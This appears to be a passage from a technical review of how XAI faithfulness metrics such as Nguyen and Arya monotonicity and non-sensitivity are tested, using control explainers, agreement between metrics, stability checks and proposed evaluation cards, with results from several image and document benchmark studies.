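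According to Quantus' *User guidelines*, normalisation and the treatment of signs also usually have a significant influence on the results. For example, the image benchmark *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) takes the absolute value of every score and then rescales each map so that its smallest value is 0 and its largest is 1. This turns the scores (5, −3, 2) into (1, ⅓, 0).

- Nguyen monotonicity stays the same, because it already uses absolute values and the order hasn't changed.
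- Arya monotonicity can change, because the feature with the score of −3 now counts as a positive scorer and the one with the score of 2 no longer does.
- Non-sensitivity can change too, because the third feature now has a score of exactly zero.

The number of features can also differ for the same image. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* evaluates explanations without merging the colour channels, so a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 features instead of 50,176. This makes an Arya test much harder to pass and triples the largest possible non-sensitivity count.

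Comparing ranks instead of scores avoids differences in units, but the ranks still depend on the removal rule and on which methods are compared. The same name can also refer to different methods. "SHAP" means Shapley value sampling in BEExAI's results and DeepSHAP in the intrusion study, while Pereira and colleagues use KernelSHAP with 200 samples. BEExAI tested Shapley value sampling and KernelSHAP on the same XGBoost models, and they scored 0.900 and 0.825 respectively on Diamonds.

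## Tests of the metrics themselves

When the correct attributions are unknown, researchers can still test a metric by checking whether it ranks control explainers last, whether its rankings agree with those from other metrics for the same property, and whether they stay stable across inputs and settings.

### What each check can establish

A control explainer is a deliberately uninformative attribution, such as random scores. A faithfulness metric should rank it below methods that use the model. If only one real method ranks below the control, that method may be bad, but if most do, the problem is more likely to be the metric. Passing this check means little on its own, because a metric that separates integrated gradients from noise may still fail to separate them from a better method.

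Agreement between two metrics is reassuring only if their errors have different causes. Suppose both metrics remove pixels by painting them black, and the network's output changes erratically when black specks appear in an image. Both metrics will then give higher scores to attributions that scatter their top pixels, and they will agree closely because they share this flaw. When two metrics disagree, we can't tell from the disagreement alone which one is wrong, or whether they measure different things.

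Stability is also compatible with being wrong, since a metric that ranked methods alphabetically would give the same ranking every time. But instability limits what a metric can do. In the standard model of measurement error, the correlation between two metrics *X* and *Y* satisfies

$$|r_{XY}| \le \sqrt{r_{XX}\, r_{YY}}$$

where *r*<sub>XX</sub> is the correlation between two independent runs of the same metric. A metric whose results correlate at only 0.25 from one run to the next cannot correlate above 0.5 with anything else.

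### Three controls on photographs

The baseline experiment by Stassin and colleagues was part of a larger test of 14 metrics. They compared nine real attribution methods with three controls:

- random scores, drawn separately for each pixel
- a Sobel filter, which marks the edges in the image without consulting the network
- a Gaussian blob, brightest at the centre and identical for every image.

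The test covered ResNet-50 and VGG-16 on the same ImageNet photographs, and a ResNet-50 on 2,000 images from CIFAR10. It included the Nguyen and Arya versions of monotonicity, with Arya's expressed as a share of steps, but not non-sensitivity.

None of the six faithfulness metrics consistently gave all three controls a bad rank. Arya monotonicity ranked the Gaussian blob best or worst of all twelve explainers, depending on the dataset. Pixel flipping and selectivity gave random scores a good rank with ResNet-50. With VGG-16, all the explainers had nearly the same average rank. Stassin and colleagues report no reversal as large for Nguyen monotonicity, but it also failed in at least one condition.

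However, the blob and the edge filter are weaker controls than random scores, because both maps could happen to be right. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, and networks may well respond to edges.

Adding many pixels per step could help explain why a control can do well on the modified Arya test. Suppose that 10 of 100 pixels each raise the output by 1, and that the other 90 have tiny effects, as often negative as positive. An evaluator adds ten pixels at a time, least important first. With the correct ranking, the first nine steps add only pixels with tiny effects, so about half of those steps raise the output. The last step adds the ten important pixels and also raises it, so the expected share of steps that raise the output is 55%. A random ranking spreads the important pixels across the steps. About two thirds of its steps include at least one of them and raise the output,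 as do about half of the rest, so the expected share is about 83%.

Stassin and colleagues also measured how well the metrics agreed, using Kendall's τ.

| Pair of metrics | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, VGG-16 | CIFAR10, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparseness and complexity | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Largest and average change under small perturbations | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Two tests that randomise the model or the class | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
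| Faithfulness correlation and Faithfulness Estimate | 0.82 | 0.73 | not significant |

No pair of faithfulness metrics was significantly correlated in all three conditions. That includes the two monotonicity metrics, despite their shared name.

The controls also affect these correlations. The twelve explainers form 66 pairs, 27 of which consist of a control and a real method. Two metrics that both ranked the controls last but ordered the rest at random would have an expected τ of 27/66, or 0.41. Moderate agreement may therefore mean only that both metrics rank noise below real methods.

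### DocXEval: the design

Saifullah and colleagues ran the broadest test that includes both of Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez's metrics. They applied attribution methods to four models that process documents such as letters, forms and receipts. BERT and RoBERTa receive only the words and their order, LiLT also receives the layout, and LayoutLMv3 receives the page image as well. The models sorted documents by type, labelled individual words (for example, as the name of an item on a receipt) or answered questions. The test used between 50 and 1,000 documents from each of eight datasets.

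Saifullah and colleagues compared 13 attribution methods, none of them a control explainer, on 17 metrics. Seven pass information backwards through the network, four change the input, and two use the model's attention weights, which control how much each part of the input draws on the others.

To choose replacement values, they replaced randomly selected parts of the input, from 10% to 80% of it, and kept the replacements that hurt the model's performance least. They reasoned that every replacement removes information, so if one hurts performance more than another, the extra damage probably comes from unfamiliar inputs. But a replacement could also do more damage because it removes more information, in which case this rule would favour replacements that leave some information behind.

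Three labels in the study refer to the metrics discussed here.

| Label | Published definition | What the study changed |
|---|---|---|
| MON | Arya monotonicity, pass or fail | adds all groups of features in order of score, including negative ones, 1% at a time |
| MON-CORR | Nguyen monotonicity | uses one fixed replacement, with the squared relative change in output as the loss |
| NON-SENS | non-sensitivity | uses the same replacement and loss, and divides the count by the number of groups |

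MON-CORR and NON-SENS also replace 1% of the groups at a time, to save computation.

### DocXEval: the method rankings

Saifullah and colleagues ranked the methods for each dataset and model, then averaged the ranks.

| Criterion | Leading methods |
|---|---|
| Axioms (completeness and non-sensitivity) | LIME, integrated gradients, raw attention, occlusion |
| Faithfulness | occlusion, raw attention, feature ablation, integrated gradients |
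| Complexity | LIME, raw attention, occlusion, feature ablation |
| Robustness | attention rollout, raw attention, integrated gradients, occlusion |

Plain gradients, guided backpropagation, input times gradient and DeepLIFT did worst on most metrics. KernelSHAP did well on completeness but poorly on the other metrics, which is unsurprising because it used 200 samples for hundreds or thousands of features. Saifullah and colleagues rate occlusion best overall, partly because its maps were easier to read than those of integrated gradients.

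Occlusion and feature ablation had a considerable lead on MON-CORR and Faithfulness Estimate, but this result is partly circular because the study used the same feature groups and replacement values for the metrics as for the attributions. Raw attention did not have this advantage, so its second place on faithfulness is more informative than feature ablation's third.

LIME and occlusion ranked first on non-sensitivity, although most methods did not differ significantly. These results depend on a threshold. The study counts a group as having no influence if the squared relative change in output is below 0.1, which is a relative change of less than about 32%. A group would therefore count as having no influence even if replacing it lowered a probability from 0.90 to 0.62.

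In a long document, few replacements are likely to have an effect above this threshold. Almost every group then belongs in *X*₀, and the score is close to the share of groups with a nonzero attribution. The explanation with 20 nonzero scores out of 1,000, which made 980 errors under the original definition, could make as few as 20 with the threshold. LIME's lasso penalty produces many zeros, so LIME's good result may reflect how few nonzero scores it gives more than how accurate its zeros are.

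### Unreliable, or measuring something else?

Saifullah and colleagues then correlated the rankings from the faithfulness metrics. Five metrics correlated strongly with one another, and Sensitivity-N, which removes random subsets of features, correlated moderately with them, at about 0.5 to 0.65. MON-CORR correlated only with Faithfulness Estimate, and only weakly. MON and infidelity correlated with no other faithfulness metric, and Saifullah and colleagues conclude that both are unreliable.

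A low correlation could instead mean that a metric measures a different property. For MON, however, the raw scores suggest that the metric is unreliable. Most explanations scored 0, as expected from such a strict test with about 100 steps. When nearly every method scores 0, the scores provide almost no ranking to correlate with. On the question-answering task, the correlations for MON were undefined.

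This verdict applies to the pass-or-fail version on long inputs, and is weak evidence about the test on a table with four columns. Reporting the share of rising steps keeps scores from clustering at 0, but Stassin and colleagues still found large reversals when they did this. Under white replacement, their version correlated negatively with pixel flipping, about three standard deviations from what unrelated rankings would give. The metric was therefore measuring something in that setting, though apparently not what pixel flipping measures.

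MON-CORR is a harder case. It separated the methods clearly. It also discards signs, which should make it disagree with Faithfulness Estimate. An attribution with the right sizes but every sign wrong can score 1 on MON-CORR and −1 on Faithfulness Estimate.

The five agreeing metrics are also less independent than they look. AOPC averages the drop in output as the highest-ranked groups are removed. ABPC is the area between the output curve for that removal order and the curve for removing the lowest-ranked groups first. The study's sufficiency metric adds the highest-ranked groups to the baseline, which produces the inputs of the second curve in reverse order. These three metrics therefore summarise only two curves, so a metric that disagrees with all three has not failed three separate tests.

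Replacing several groups at once may also add noise. If each word is a group and there are 500 of them, replacing 1% at a time means replacing five words together. If the metric compares each word's score with the joint effect of five words, and their effects are positive, independent and equally variable, even a perfect attribution would have a correlation of only about 1/√5, or 0.45, with the measured effects.

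The evidence against MON-CORR is therefore much weaker than the evidence against MON. Saifullah and colleagues have published the average scores for every dataset, so others could check whether MON-CORR ranks methods consistently across datasets. If it does, the low correlations would suggest that it measures something different; otherwise, noise would be the simpler explanation.

### Disagreement among other metrics

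Two large image studies suggest that monotonicity is not an isolated case. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) tested 14 attribution methods on eight datasets, with 256 correctly classified images from each. Its metrics include deletion, insertion, Sensitivity-n and infidelity, but not monotonicity or non-sensitivity.

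Most of these metrics correlated weakly with one another. On small images such as handwritten digits, most methods scored significantly better than random attributions on nearly every metric. On large photographs, different groups of methods did well on different metrics.

To measure stability across images, Gevaert and colleagues ranked the methods separately for each image and calculated Krippendorff's α,

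$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones average about 0. Most metrics had low values. Comparing two methods directly gave equally variable results: DeepSHAP scored better than DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of the ImageNet images for most metrics, but worse on most of the handwritten digits. The variation could come from the metrics, or the better method could really differ between datasets, and α doesn't distinguish the two.

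Gevaert and colleagues found that ImageNet deletion scores with average-value, blurred and random replacements correlated between 0.75 and 0.87, and they call different versions of one metric largely redundant. These correlations don't contradict the baseline experiment by Stassin and colleagues. Gevaert and colleagues calculated them between metric scores and then averaged over methods, so they show whether the same images score high under both versions. If a new baseline raised all of one method's scores by the same amount, that method's correlation would remain 1 even if its rank improved. The experiment by Stassin and colleagues compared rankings, so it is more relevant to anyone who wants to rank methods.

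*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduced LATEC, a benchmark with 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics. It covers photographs, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, which represent an object's surface as a set of points. One of its 11 faithfulness metrics, labelled MC, is almost certainly monotonicity correlation, another name for Nguyen monotonicity. LATEC does not include non-sensitivity or Arya monotonicity.

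For each attribution method, Klein and colleagues tested whether the ranks from different metrics varied less than random ranks would. The metrics agreed in a large majority of cases for KernelSHAP, DeepSHAP and Expected Gradients, but in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, input times gradient, DeepLIFT and the class activation mapping method Score-CAM.

Faithfulness metrics can disagree more than random rankings would. On point clouds, raw attention ranks between first and third of 14 methods on five metrics and between 11th and 14th on the other six. Its ranks have a standard deviation of 5.4, compared with 4.0 for random ranks. Noise alone would rarely produce such a split, so the metrics probably measure different things.

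In the published ranks for point clouds, MC has a Spearman correlation of 0.78 with pixel flipping and 0.71 with deletion, but −0.75 with sufficiency. If MC is Nguyen monotonicity, then that metric agrees with some other metrics here, although it was an outlier for documents. The scans are less useful for this comparison because the columns for MC, faithfulness correlation and Faithfulness Estimate are identical for all 17 methods. Three different formulas are very unlikely to produce identical columns, so the code or the table probably contains an error.

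Occlusion is expected to do well on Nguyen monotonicity, but it ranks 14th of 17 on MC for photographs and 13th of 14 for point clouds, though it was among the best methods for documents. Its similarity to the metric may help only when both use the same feature groups and replacement values, as they did in the document study.

Klein and colleagues recommend using many metrics and reporting the spread of the ranks alongside their average. This protects against a single odd metric, but not against a fault that most of the metrics share. Their benchmark has no control explainers, which could reveal such a fault.

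MetaQuantus, which Hedström, Bommer and colleagues presented in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023), combines two of the checks. It disturbs the input or the model slightly, which should hardly change a metric's results, and then severely, which should change them a lot. Its main benchmark covers ten metrics, including faithfulness correlation and pixel flipping, but not monotonicity or non-sensitivity.

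| Study | Arya monotonicity | Nguyen monotonicity | Non-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stassin and colleagues | as a share of steps | yes | no |
| Saifullah and colleagues | yes | modified | modified |
| Gevaert and colleagues | no | no | no |
| Klein and colleagues | no | almost certainly | no |
| MetaQuantus | no | no | no |

### Order without size

A metric can pass all three checks and still leave out information that users care about. *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* (Walker, Simon and colleagues, 2024) criticises tests that perturb an image's pixels in order of attribution, because the result depends only on how the pixels are ranked. The paper's alternative also measures whether the size of the attributions matches the model's response.

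The criticism applies to all three monotonicity metrics. For *f* = 100*a* + 2*b* + *c*, with all inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of zero, the attributions (100, 2, 1) and (3, 2, 1) have the same order. They therefore get the same result on each metric, although the second suggests that *a* matters only 1.5 times as much as *b*. The Pearson correlation with the effects is 1 for the first and 0.87 for the second. The two also get the same result on non-sensitivity, because neither contains a zero.

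Rank-based metrics ignore the size of attribution scores partly by design, since comparing ranks avoids penalising a method for its units. Testing size makes most sense for methods such as integrated gradients and Shapley values, whose scores are meant to add up to a change in output. Rank-based metrics leave much of this property untested.

### Evaluation cards

Many of these problems would be easier to spot if papers described new metrics in a standard way. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, from May 2026, proposes a short form modelled on the cards that developers publish with machine learning models. The paper draws on eleven surveys of evaluation metrics. Each card would list a metric's target property, assumptions, validation evidence, relationship to other metrics, known failure cases and "gaming risk", meaning how a method could score well without giving better explanations.

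The paper fills in a card for the deletion metric. The card lists one gaming risk, which is that a method could pick pixels whose removal creates unnatural patterns, so that the network's confidence falls for the wrong reason. The paper suggests adding the cards to the reproducibility checklists that conferences already use.

The card accompanies the study that introduces a metric, but other researchers often find the metric's failures years later, so someone would have to keep the card up to date. The researchers who propose a metric also have little incentive to look hard for its faults. Brief cards for the two metrics of Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez could contain the following today.

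| Field | Nguyen monotonicity | Non-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Target property | Faithfulness of the order of the scores | Agreement between zero scores and lack of influence |
| Grounding | Calculation only, no human judges | Calculation only, no human judges |
| Assumptions | Changing one feature at a time captures its importance, and the replacement values are suitable | The replacement values reveal any influence, and the thresholds for zero are suitable |
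| Validation evidence | Did not rank controls last in every test; agreement with other metrics varies by study | One large study, without controls; few significant differences between methods |
| Gaming risk | Report the expected losses as the attribution | Give every feature a small nonzero score when all have some influence |
| Known failure cases | Features that can replace each other; wrong signs | Features that matter only jointly; short explanations of models that use every feature |
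| Related metrics | Faithfulness Estimate; not interchangeable with Arya or XAI-Bench monotonicity | The Sensitivity(b) axiom, which covers only false credit |

Arya monotonicity needs its own card. A method can game the metric by giving a positive score to one feature that raises the output and zero to all the others. The metric's known failure cases include long inputs, where almost every explanation fails.
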